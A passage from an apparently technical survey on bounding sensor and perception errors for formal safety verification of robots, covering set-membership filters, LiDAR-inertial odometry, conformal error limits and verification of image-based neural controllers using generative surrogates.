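x(t+1) = −0.5x(t) − 1.5v(t) + w(t),

and the robot jumps past the mark at every step, landing half as far away on the other side. A constant bias of 0.05 still moves its resting place by only 0.05. Fresh errors can change sign in time with the jumps and push it up to 0.15 away, so the simple program's bound on the sensor's effect is three times too wide.

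The problem is worse for speeds. If a position sensor has a constant bias of 0.05 metres, the bias cancels when a program subtracts two readings to calculate a speed. A program that treats the two errors as unrelated must allow for an error of up to 0.1 metres in the difference. At ten readings a second, this makes the speed uncertain by 1 metre per second in either direction.

The remedy is to add the bias b to the list of states, with the rule b(t+1) = b(t). In a zonotope, the bias then has one generator for the whole run instead of a new one at every step. Other sensors can also narrow the range of possible biases. A gyroscope measures the sum of the rotation speed and the bias, so it cannot separate them on its own. *Invariant Stochastic Filtering on SE(3) for Inertial-Encoder State Estimation* (2026) separates them on robot arms with encoders that measure the joint angles. That method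 is probabilistic, but the same reasoning works with sets. If the gyroscope's readings add up to 10.6 degrees in ten seconds and the encoder puts the turn between 9.9 and 10.1 degrees, then, ignoring random error, the average bias is between 0.05 and 0.07 degrees per second.

Treating a drifting sensor bias as constant is unsound unless the bounds are wide enough to include the drift. *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) recommends modeling the bias as constant only if it is assumed to change over a longer time than the experiment lasts.

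### Set-membership filters

Robots usually combine readings from several sensors in a filter, a program that updates its estimate of the state with each reading. A set-membership filter stores a set that contains the true state. It predicts how the set will change as the robot moves, then keeps only the predicted states that are consistent with the new reading.

After one step, the original robot on the track was between 0.415 and 0.585. If its sensor now reads 0.60, its position is also between 0.55 and 0.65. The robot is therefore between 0.55 and 0.585, and the width of the set has fallen from 0.17 to 0.035.

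The intersection of two ellipsoids is not generally an ellipsoid, so the filter has to enclose the result in a larger ellipsoid. Zonotopes have the same problem. Constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose segments have to satisfy linear equations, avoid it. They can represent any polytope, and their intersections are exact. However, each intersection adds equations, and even checking whether a point belongs to the set requires solving a linear program. In *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes*, Robbins, Siefert and Pangborn (2025) made the calculations fast enough to locate a real robot while it moved.

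Orientation also needs separate treatment because rotations in three dimensions do not add like distances. *The Invariant Zonotopic Set-Membership Filter for State Estimation on Groups* represents the error as the movement that would take the estimated position and heading to the true ones. In simulations of a vehicle with a poor starting estimate, this roughly halved the error of the set's centre compared with an ordinary zonotope filter.

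A limit that is too small can go unnoticed. Suppose the robot was at 0.50 and the sensor was off by 0.10, twice its assumed limit. The filter would compute the same interval from 0.55 to 0.585, which does not contain the robot. A reading of 0.70 would have exposed the problem, because the two intervals would no longer overlap.

*Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) simulates distance measurements that sometimes exceed their assumed error limits. The program locates an object from three to ten distances, assuming that each is accurate to within 2 per cent, but each has a one in ten chance of exceeding that limit, with errors of up to 50 per cent. With ten independent distances, at least one exceeds the limit in 65 per cent of cases. If no location fits all the measurements within their limits, the program finds the smallest enlargement of the limits that allows one. Needing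 to enlarge them proves that at least one measurement exceeded its limit, but an outlier that is consistent with the other measurements goes undetected.

### A laser scanner and an inertial unit

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, built a set-membership filter for real robots. Odometry means estimating a robot's movement from its own sensors. The filter combines data from a LiDAR and an IMU and returns two ellipsoids, one for position error and one for orientation error.

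Each laser reading consists of a distance and a direction. Zhu and colleagues assume that the distance is off by at most b_r and the direction by an angle of at most b_φ. They enclose these errors in an ellipsoid with the shape matrix diag(3b_r², 3b_φ², 3b_φ²), which passes through the corners of the box with those limits and has 2.7 times its volume. The limit on direction applies to the total angle rather than to each of its two components, so the true set is a cylinder, and an ellipsoid with half the volume of theirs would contain it.

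The program then converts the errors to metres. A distance error moves the point along the beam, while an angular error moves it sideways in proportion to the distance. An angular error of 0.1 degrees (0.00175 radians) moves the point about 9 centimetres at 50 metres but less than 1 centimetre at 5 metres. Distant points therefore need larger sets, and one fixed radius would not suit the whole scan.

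Next comes scan matching. The iterative closest point algorithm pairs each point with a nearby surface in a map of earlier scans, and looks for the robot position and rotation that bring the points closest to their surfaces. Zhu and colleagues calculate how much the result would change if point i moved slightly, which gives a matrix J(i) for each point:

error in position and rotation ≈ the sum over all points i of J(i) × (error of point i)

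The set for the left side is the Minkowski sum of the transformed ellipsoids, which the program encloses in a single ellipsoid.

This sum allows every point to be wrong in the same direction. If 1,000 points lie on a wall ahead and each distance is off by up to 3 centimetres, the robot's distance from the wall is also uncertain by 3 centimetres. If the errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.03 centimetres. The actual uncertainty probably lies between these figures, because averaging greatly reduces random errors but not an offset shared by all the beams.

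The program uses the IMU to predict where the robot has moved. It measures the IMU's biases while the robot stands still at the start. To keep the calculation small, it leaves these biases out of the state and adds the remaining bias error again at every step. It also obtains velocities by subtracting successive positions as if their errors were unrelated. Both shortcuts keep the bounds sound but make them looser. Finally, the program intersects the IMU-based prediction with the set from scan matching and encloses the result in an ellipsoid.

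Scan matching can fail even if every laser reading stays within its limits. In a long corridor, the walls look the same as the robot moves forward, so the algorithm may compute the wrong position. The program detects directions in which a shift barely changes the fit, and uses only the IMU's prediction in those directions. On a recording from a long corridor, the position sets always contained the true position with this check and never did without it.

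Zhu and colleagues compared their sets with the 99.73 per cent confidence regions of probabilistic systems. On ten recordings from a wheeled robot, their sets always contained the true position. The regions from PALoc, a competing method that estimates its own uncertainty, contained it 13, 51 or 74 per cent of the time, depending on how much noise the user assumed. Another method reached 85 per cent, but its position estimates were off by 5 metres on average. On nine drone flights, Zhu and colleagues' sets again always contained the true position, and no competing method averaged more than 69 per cent. The centres of their sets were also accurate position estimates, with average errors of 0.19 metres for the wheeled robot and 0.13 metres for the drone.

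Coverage alone doesn't make a set useful, since a large enough set would contain everything. In three indoor recordings, PALoc also reached 100 per cent coverage once it assumed more noise, so the sizes can be compared. Its intervals averaged 3.39 metres in length, against 1.79 metres for the new method. The centres were off by only 0.23 to 0.35 metres, but the new method's intervals still extend about 0.9 metres in either direction, so a robot relying on them could not prove that it would fit through an ordinary doorway.

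Zhu and colleagues attribute the rival methods' poor coverage to the Gaussian distribution itself, but their experiments do not isolate that cause. They ran the rival methods with noise settings that treat the errors of different points as independent, and they say that probabilistic systems often ignore the uncertainty of the map. Either could make a confidence region far too small.

The guarantee Zhu and colleagues give rests partly on sampling, although they call their sets deterministic. Several steps replace a nonlinear relationship with a linear one, and the program adds a small set to account for the difference. To size this set, they calculated the difference for random errors within the limits and multiplied the largest value by a safety factor. Errors they did not sample could produce a larger difference. They also neglect any error in the measured position of the LiDAR relative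 to the IMU.

### Where the limits come from

Bounds on sensor noise usually start from data sheets, but many data-sheet figures are statistics, not maximums. The robot-arm method mentioned above, for example, uses a figure for how fast the gyroscope's bias typically drifts. Zhu and colleagues checked the manufacturers' specifications against separate calibration recordings. Their bound was the largest recorded error multiplied by a fixed factor greater than one, or the manufacturer's stated maximum if that was larger.

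The largest error in a log may be smaller than the largest error the sensor can produce. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 independent errors and uses the largest as the limit. The error in the next reading has about a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding that limit. Over the next 600 readings, the chance that at least one error exceeds it is 600/1,600, or 37.5 per cent, because the largest of all 1,600 errors is equally likely to be any of them.

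Readings from the same run also share a bias, so a long recording of one run may contain little information about the next. In the hardware test in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026), for example, a disturbance set estimated from a single run was too optimistic, so the final set used pooled data from three runs. On a separate run, the resulting reachable sets had coverage of 96.4, 98.2 and 98.2 per cent for targets of 90, 95 and 99 per cent, narrowly missing the strictest target.

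An engineer often cannot see the sensor error directly, because the recordings mix it with disturbances of the motion and mistakes in the model. Reachset conformance deals with all of these together. It starts from the condition behind conformance checking, which *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) writes for every recorded run m and every time t as

y_m(t) ∈ R_m(t).

The task is to find the smallest error sets that satisfy this condition. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) recounts that early methods included gradually enlarging the sets until they accounted for every recording. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2012 paper by Althoff and Dolan. It contrasts the idea with methods that need a noise limit in advance, where too wide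 a limit gives needlessly large sets and too narrow a limit may leave no model that fits the data.

The most general version so far is in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026). The engineer chooses the generators of each error set, and a linear program finds a scaling factor for each generator. The program makes the predicted reachable sets as small as possible while keeping every recorded output explainable by some permitted combination of errors. It is linear because both the measure of size and the conditions are linear in the scaling factors. Solving it usually took seconds for runs of five to twenty steps.

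The program puts the error wherever it enlarges the predictions least, so the set it assigns to the sensor may not match the sensor's real error. This ambiguity shrinks if the recordings contain the full state. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses full-state recordings of a simulated cart that balances a pole. When noise was added only to the velocities, the method found disturbances only in the velocities.

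The method also gives a figure for new runs. If it fits d factors to n recorded runs, then on average a new run stays within the predicted sets with a probability of at least

1 − d/(n+1).

For a simulated pendulum with five factors and 500 runs, this probability is 99 per cent. An unlucky collection of recordings could give a worse result than the average, so Lützow and colleagues also derived a stricter guarantee. With the same 500 runs, the probability is at least 95 per cent, with a confidence above 99.9999 per cent. Raising the 95 per cent to 98 per cent would take about 1,160 runs.

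The method was also tested on recordings from a KUKA industrial robot arm. With 200 recorded stretches of half a second each, the formula guarantees about 97 per cent coverage, and the sets covered 98 per cent of new stretches. The recordings had been smoothed first, so the result applies to the filtered signals and is weaker evidence about raw sensor noise.

Reachset conformance checks each moment separately, so it can lose the link between errors at different times. In an example from the same paper, a single disturbance moves a resting pendulum to the left or right, and two successive readings then show it on the same side. The sets for the two moments also allow the first reading to be on the left and the second on the right. Trace conformance is stricter and requires one permitted run of the model to reproduce the whole recording. In the pendulum experiment, the models fitted for trace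 conformance needed sets of about the same size and reproduced 98 per cent of new runs, whereas those fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none. Reachset conformance is enough for checking whether the robot is in an unsafe place at a given moment.

Both guarantees assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones. If someone replaces a sensor or the robot moves to a hotter site, the formula no longer applies. A new statistical guarantee requires new recordings, and until then an engineer can enlarge the sets by judgement.

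### Cutting off a Gaussian

The gyroscope noise shown in *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* is close to Gaussian, so a bounded set for it needs a cut-off, usually a multiple of the standard deviation σ. A cut-off that looks safe for one reading may be too small for a whole run, because a robot with six independent measurements per step takes 600 readings in 100 steps.

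| Cut-off | Chance that one reading exceeds it | Chance that at least one of 600 does |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.27% | 80% |
| 4σ | 0.0063% | 3.7% |
| 5σ | 0.00006% | 0.03% |

With a 3σ box, the assumption behind the proof fails in four runs out of five, so the proof does not cover those runs. They can still end without a collision, because one reading slightly outside the box will usually do no harm.

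The table assumes independent errors. Without that assumption, the union bound still holds:

P(at least one error leaves its set) ≤ the sum of the probabilities for the individual readings

To keep the risk for the whole run below 1 per cent, the engineer can divide 1 per cent by 600 and use the result as the risk allowed for each reading, which gives a cut-off of 4.3σ. An hour at 100 steps per second contains more than two million readings, but the cut-off rises only to about 5.9σ. If the errors are strongly correlated, the union bound overestimates the risk. In the extreme case of a pure bias, either all the readings from one sensor fall outside the set or none do.

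If the noise is Gaussian, the bound needs to widen only slightly to cover a longer run, because the tails of the distribution are so thin. An error beyond 5σ should occur about once in 1.7 million readings, so few engineers have enough data to check that their sensor behaves this way. If large errors are more common than in a Gaussian, the calculated risk is too low.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids assumptions about the tails by scoring each run as a whole. The method fits a model to some recorded runs and uses it to predict others. For each predicted run, it divides the prediction errors at each step by their typical size at that step and takes the largest result as the run's score. It then makes the reachable sets just wide enough to contain every run whose score is at or below a chosen value.

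Fifty-nine calibration runs are enough to state with 95 per cent confidence that a new run, however many steps it has, will stay inside the sets from start to finish at least 95 per cent of the time. If more than 5 per cent of all runs scored above the highest recorded score, the chance of 59 runs in a row without such a score would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, which is just below 0.05. This method is impractical for very small risks, since showing that a risk is below one in a million would take about three million runs.

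### Are worst-case sets too wide?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the noise of real sensors is bounded, so a Gaussian is only an approximation, and that the true distribution changes with distance in ways that are impractical to calibrate. They are right that the noise is bounded, but the bound implied by a sensor's range is too wide to be useful. For example, a LiDAR that reports distances of up to 100 metres cannot overestimate a distance by more than 100 metres. Engineers use a far narrower bound, and they need evidence for it just as they would for a distribution.

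The main objection to worst-case sets is that they don't account for random errors averaging out. Suppose a gyroscope delivers 100 readings a second, each with a random error of up to 0.1 degrees per second. After a minute, the worst-case heading error is 6 degrees. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, and 0.1 degrees per second is their 3σ limit, the 3σ limit on the heading error is 0.08 degrees, almost 80 times smaller. A constant bias of 0.1 degrees per second, however, would produce the full 6 degrees. It therefore makes sense to bound the bias with a set and apply a probabilistic cut-off to the accumulated random error. This cut-off is easy to apply if the whole loop is linear, because the accumulated error is then also Gaussian, but the error is generally not Gaussian when the loop contains a neural network.

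When the unknown quantity stays fixed, more data can shrink the set of values it might have. If a LiDAR measures the same distance 100 times with errors spread evenly between −3 and 3 centimetres, each reading gives a 6-centimetre interval that contains the true distance. The intersection of all 100 intervals is about 0.12 centimetres wide on average. With T readings, this width shrinks in proportion to 1/T, faster than the standard error of an average, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) proves a rate of about 1/T for estimating the equations of motion of a linear system, provided that errors near the limit are common enough.

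That advantage depends on a tight limit. If the engineer assumes 3.5 centimetres in the LiDAR example, the intersection can never become narrower than 1 centimetre, however many readings the robot takes. If he assumes 2.5, the intervals will eventually have no point in common. Narrowing the estimate is harder in several dimensions, because errors close to any particular part of the boundary are rarer. *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* first derives a guarantee for general shapes that is much weaker than the one for least squares, although the method performs well in experiments. The paper then looks for a better guarantee.

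A compromise is to limit the readings jointly. Brändle and colleagues do this by bounding the sample covariance of the noise, which depends on all the readings. For 600 independent Gaussian errors, separate limits of 4.3σ allow every error to be 4.3σ at once, so their average can also be 4.3σ. A joint limit can bound the sum of the squared errors, which is below about 684σ² with 99 per cent probability. This limits the average to 1.07σ, a quarter of what the separate limits allow, although the average will stay within about 0.1σ with the same probability.

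## Camera images, lighting and the error of perception networks

A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, and nearly all of them depend on the robot's position, the objects around it and the light. If the robot turns slightly or a cloud passes, thousands of the numbers change together. An input set that lets each number vary independently is therefore far too large.

### Why a box around each pixel fails

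Suppose a camera sees a dark road with a vertical white marking two pixels wide, and the marking may start in any of four neighbouring columns. Five pixels in each row can then be either black or white. A box that contains all four images lets those five pixels vary independently, so it allows 32 black-and-white patterns per row, including no marking at all and a marking five pixels wide. With 100 rows that also vary independently, the box contains 32¹⁰⁰ black-and-white images, but the camera can produce only four of them. The network may steer off the road for some of the others, and the proof would then fail because of images that never occur.

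A norm ball with the same radius for every pixel is worse still. Moving the marking by one column changes some pixels from black to white, so the radius has to equal the full range of brightness, and the ball then contains every possible image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) make the same objection in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They argue that a slight change of camera angle could alter every pixel, so bounds on separate pixels would have to be too loose to be useful.

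Changes in lighting cause a similar problem. If a cloud halves the brightness of a scene, one number describes the change. A pixel box that covers this change also contains every image in which the pixels dim by different amounts within the same range. Such boxes suit an attacker who can alter pixels one by one, but modelling a moving camera in changing daylight requires a set with fewer degrees of freedom.

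### Sets built from the geometry of the scene

Estornell and colleagues describe an image by the movements of the objects in it. One of their examples is Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms. For each arm, the program stores a picture, a mask that marks which pixels the arm covers, and a rule that turns the robot's state into a movement of the picture. The first arm rotates by its joint angle θ₁. The second rotates by its own angle and also moves with the end of the first arm, by r cos θ₁ and r sin θ₁, where r is the first arm's length in pixels. A range of joint angles therefore gives a range of movements for both pictures.

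The program then bounds each pixel by linear functions of these movements. Suppose a white line one pixel wide shifts sideways by a distance s of up to one pixel. If the camera blends neighbouring pixels, the line's old pixel has brightness 1 − s and the pixel beside it has brightness s. The two always add up to 1, and the linear functions preserve this because both contain the same s. A box, which bounds each pixel separately, would allow any sum from 0 to 2.

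An existing tool called DeepG finds these functions for each object. It fits them to sampled movements and then adjusts them until they hold over the whole range. To reassemble the image, the program uses the rule by which graphics software places one picture in front of another:

pixel = m × object + (1 − m) × background

Here m is the mask value, which is 1 where the object covers the pixel and 0 elsewhere. Scenes with several objects require more products of this kind. A modified version of CROWN bounds the products and propagates these bounds through the controller, which gives a range of commands.

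Estornell and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and Acrobot. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the image took 4 seconds per step for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The reachable sets remained informative for several steps and then loosened, most of all for Acrobot's second arm. Some of this looseness probably arises because the last stage bounds the command before combining it with the motion, which also caused the wider bounds for the robot on the track. Larger images also tended to give looser bounds, but each image size needed its own controller, so the controllers' behaviour may be the cause.

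These bounds are sound if the rules for the objects are correct, which is a safe assumption for a simulation that draws two arms on a plain background. On a street, nobody can list every object in advance, and a shadow, a reflection or mud on the lens would produce images outside the set. The framework can handle overall changes in brightness and contrast with two more parameters, but the experiments included only movements. Estornell and colleagues say that real-world use would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

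### Bounding the error of the perception network

Many perception networks reduce an image to a few numbers, such as the robot's distance from the centre of its lane. In that case an engineer can leave the images out of the analysis and write the network's output as

y = g(x) + v,

where g(x) is the true value of the quantity and v is the perception error. The error covers everything that goes wrong between the scene and the output, including glare, blur and the network's own mistakes. In the control loop it acts like sensor noise, so the earlier methods apply as soon as v has a limit. Lin and colleagues' analysis of the taxiing aircraft used limits of this kind.

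No data sheet lists the largest error of a perception network. One way to get a limit from recordings is conformal prediction, which underlies Huang and colleagues' method of scoring whole runs. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Record N runs in which the true state is available, and calculate the perception error at every step.
2. Give each run a score equal to its largest error.
3. Choose an acceptable risk α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
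4. Use that score as the error limit for every step of a new run.

With 99 runs and a risk of 5 per cent, the limit is the 95th smallest score. If the new run takes place under the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it stays within the limit with a probability of at least 95 per cent. At the same risk, the method gives no finite limit with fewer than 19 runs, because the required position lies beyond the end of the list. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new run could have been any of the recorded ones.

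A single limit on perception error is often too conservative, because the error depends on where the robot is and what it is doing. Images blur at high speed, and laser beams reflect badly from some angles. The limit has to cover the worst case, so the analysis assumes errors of that size everywhere. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the possible states into regions and give each region its own limit. A run's score for a region is its largest error while the robot is there. They divide the total risk among the regions and use the union bound to combine the regional limits into a guarantee for the whole run.

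Using more regions helps only if the errors differ enough between them, because the regions must share the risk. Suppose 1,500 recorded runs all pass through every region. With one region and a risk of 5 per cent, the limit is the 75th largest score. With seven regions that share the risk equally, each region's limit is its tenth largest score, which is closer to the maximum. Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to choose the boundaries and the division of the risk. It tries many random choices, keeps the better half and recombines them, favouring small limits in the regions that the robot visits early and often.

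Geng and colleagues' first test was Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must gain momentum by first rolling up the opposite slope. A network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image. They blurred the images, which made the network's errors much larger at some positions than at others. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps and kept half of them for testing. For comparison, they used an earlier conformal method, whose limit varies with time instead of position.

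With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best result of the time-based method. With only two regions, they added up to more than 9. The error limits with seven regions held in 95.2 per cent of the test runs, compared with 94.2 per cent for the time-based method, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the program has to follow each possibility separately, and the number of branches multiplies.

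The second test used a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner to drive around a corner. Most of its large errors occurred near the corner. The improvement in this test was small. The best version produced reachable sets with a total area of 2.46 square metres, compared with 2.47 for the time-based method, and proved that the car stays at least 21 centimetres from the walls instead of 20. This version's limits held in 97.5 per cent of test runs, more than the 95 per cent it was designed for, so they could have been tighter.

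Even if all its assumptions hold, the resulting guarantee is weaker than an ordinary set-based one, which covers every start in the initial set. The weaker guarantee applies to a start drawn at random from the same distribution as the recorded starts, so a 95 per cent guarantee could be correct even if the car always left its computed sets from 4 per cent of its starting positions.

Like the limits fitted to sensor recordings, these limits lose their guarantee if conditions change after calibration. In the Mountain Car test, the network had trained on sharp images, but the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs. If the blur had appeared only after calibration, the guarantee would no longer have applied. Even a change to the controller can invalidate the guarantee, because the robot then visits different states. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent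 Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for groups of robots that update their safety margins, which changes how they behave and therefore which errors they encounter.

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, measured how far coverage can fall when the images change. The task is to estimate a satellite's position and orientation from one image. The training images come from a simulator, and the test images are photographs of a physical model, taken in diffuse light or under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. The simulator does not reproduce glare, hard shadows or overexposed pixels. Dolgov used 1,000 simulated images to calculate regions that should contain the true orientation 90 per cent of the time, and on new simulated images they did. On the photographs, the regions contained the true orientation 21 to 38 per cent of the time in diffuse light and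 9 to 15 per cent under the sun lamp.

The network was deliberately simple. One of the better versions was off by an average of 18 degrees on simulated images and 84 degrees under the sun lamp. A stronger network might lose less coverage, but conformal prediction does not prevent that loss. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) points out that the regions keep a plausible size and shape, so the output does not reveal the failure. Recalibrating with real images would restore the guarantee, but no labelled images from orbit exist. Recalibration is often possible for ground robots, because engineers can record real images while an external system tracks the robot's true position.

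### Replacing the camera with a generator

A perception surrogate keeps the images in the analysis but replaces the camera with a network that generates them. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) introduced the approach in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Their task was steering a taxiing aircraft by a wing camera, as in Lin and colleagues' first case study, and they described the aircraft's state by its sideways position and heading.

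Katz and colleagues took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network, the generator, produces images, and a competing network is trained to distinguish them from the training images. This generator receives the aircraft's state and two numbers called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

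The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two form a single network that turns four numbers into a steering command. A verifier can bound the command over a box of those four numbers without a separate description of the possible images. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and proved that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. They also proved that it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds.

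The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To check for images it can't produce, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest one it can. This exposed a fault in one of two simplified generators they had trained, which seemed to produce only views between the centreline dashes. A proof based on it would have left out large parts of the runway. They used the other generator, but it produced faulty images when the latent variables were near the ends of their range, −1 to 1, so they cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. The latent variables have no physical unit, so it's hard to tell which views such a cut removes.

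### Emergency braking

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) tightened the bounds for the taxiing aircraft and added a harder benchmark in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Katz and colleagues had bounded the command separately from the motion and rounded the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues kept the command linked to the state and joined two steps into one large network before rounding. The set in which the aircraft eventually remains shrank from 661 cells to 240.

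In the new benchmark, a car has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The car's state is its distance from that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second. This state space is divided into 100 × 100 cells. A GAN with four latent variables generates a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale image, and a network uses the image to estimate the distance. A second network uses this estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times a second.

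Rounding after each step made it impossible to prove any cell safe. A car in the slowest row of cells travels at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but each cell is 60 centimetres long. If the set of states the car might reach extends slightly into the next cell, the program has to include that whole cell, and after enough steps the set reaches the obstacle. Joining two steps before rounding allowed Cai and colleagues to prove 384 cells safe, and joining three allowed 2,669. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 unresolved. Reducing the control rate to 5 times a second made the car brake slightly worse, but left only 3.5 per cent of the cells unresolved because fewer steps meant less rounding.

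Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, resolved the remaining cells. Their program simulates thousands of runs from each cell to look for a collision. If it finds none, it bounds the motion forwards in time, splits the cell where necessary, and works backwards from a collision if the cell is still unresolved. They used the same GAN as Cai and colleagues, and also analysed a colour version of the benchmark with a new surrogate.

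| Surrogate | Analysis | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

A falsified cell contains at least one state from which the simulated car crashes, though the controller may not be the cause. With the benchmark's strongest braking, about 7.9 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop. In nearly a third of the state space, no controller could prevent the collision, and those states account for most of the falsified cells.

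The complete grey-image analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor), fewer than 10 of them on the cells that Cai and colleagues had already verified. Akinwande and colleagues reported the colour analysis after 550 GPU-hours, when they had not yet tried 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. They estimate that the full colour analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

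### Latent variables with a physical meaning

A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell which weather or lighting a proof over a box of them covers. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables. They used a world model, which is a network that learns to generate what a robot would observe. Theirs is deterministic, so it generates exactly one image for each state.

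On four control tasks, the deterministic model gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a GAN's, and its images were closer to the camera's. The bounds are narrower partly because the guarantee is weaker, covering one image per state instead of many. Geng and colleagues argue that the GAN's extra variation is mostly spurious, and its images did vary in parts of the background irrelevant to the task. But the deterministic model also leaves out real variation, because a single image cannot show how the same position looks at both noon and dusk.

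Akinwande and colleagues therefore put latent variables back, but tied them to physical quantities. In the colour braking model, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The car's state determines the layout of the image, and the sun's altitude rescales and shifts the image's colours and brightness. The model has fewer than 29,000 parameters and was trained on runs in the CARLA driving simulator that recorded the sun's altitude with each image. An engineer can specify the range of lighting conditions directly, for example as all sun altitudes above 20 degrees.

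The analysis lets the sun's altitude take a new value at every step, so the sun may jump from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second. This is sound but less precise than it could be, like treating a constant sensor bias as a new error at every step.

Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely each surrogate reproduces simulated camera images that they had not used to train their own models. They used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, and root mean square error, for which lower is better.

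| Benchmark | Surrogate | Parameters | Structural similarity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 232,000 | 0.849 | 0.041 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.904 | 0.032 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 | 0.186 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.713 | 0.167 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.489 | 0.191 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.823 | 0.118 |

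The taxiing comparison is the most convincing, because the world model did better even though the GAN's training had included the test images. The braking comparison gives the world models an advantage, because they were trained on the same set of simulated drives that the test images came from, while the GANs' training images are unpublished. The colour model also received the correct sun altitude for each test image.

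The result for grey images gives an answer for every cell, but it relies on a GAN whose images look little like the simulator's, with a similarity of only 0.449. The colour result gives answers for fewer cells but is more informative about the scene.

Similar images don't guarantee similar commands. Geng and colleagues trained their Mountain Car model once to reproduce the images alone and once to reproduce the controller's commands as well. The first version had the lower image error, 0.0023 against 0.0029, but its average command error was 0.25 against 0.02. As a result, its runs strayed from the real ones by 3 per cent of the range of states, compared with 0.07 per cent for the second version. However, the second version is fitted to one controller and may need retraining when the controller changes. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this dependence by training on images alone.

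### The cost of verifying attention

Another limitation of the colour result is that Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original benchmark's distance-estimation network with a convolutional network, which applies the same fixed weights everywhere in the image. The original network uses attention, which weighs each part of an image according to the contents of the other parts.

Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x × x lies between 0 and 1, but a program that treats the two factors as unrelated computes a range of −1 to 1. Attention layers contain many such products, and computing tight bounds for them efficiently is still an open problem.

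Akinwande and colleagues gave three distance estimators about 10 GPU-hours each, starting with the same block of cells:

| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells verified | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original attention network | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

Of the two networks with about the same size and accuracy, the one with attention had fewer than half as many verified cells. The original network was the most accurate of the three and by far the slowest to verify. Choosing the convolutional network to obtain a proof therefore means accepting more than twice the original's average distance error. Cai and colleagues verified 5,707 cells of an attention-based version, but with fewer control steps per second. This took about 3,600 hours of computing, nearly ten times as long as for their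 convolutional version, partly because the attention-based version used colour images and a larger generator.

### From the surrogate to the real camera

A proof that uses a surrogate is two steps removed from a real camera, because the surrogate approximates a simulator and the simulator approximates the camera. Akinwande and colleagues measured the difference between surrogate and simulator with their image scores, but no formal result bounds it, and they have not yet trained their models on real images. Dolgov's photographs of the satellite model show how large the difference between simulator and camera can be when the simulator handles glare and shadows poorly. The braking proof does not cover rain or dirt on the lens, because its sun-altitude variable does not account for them.

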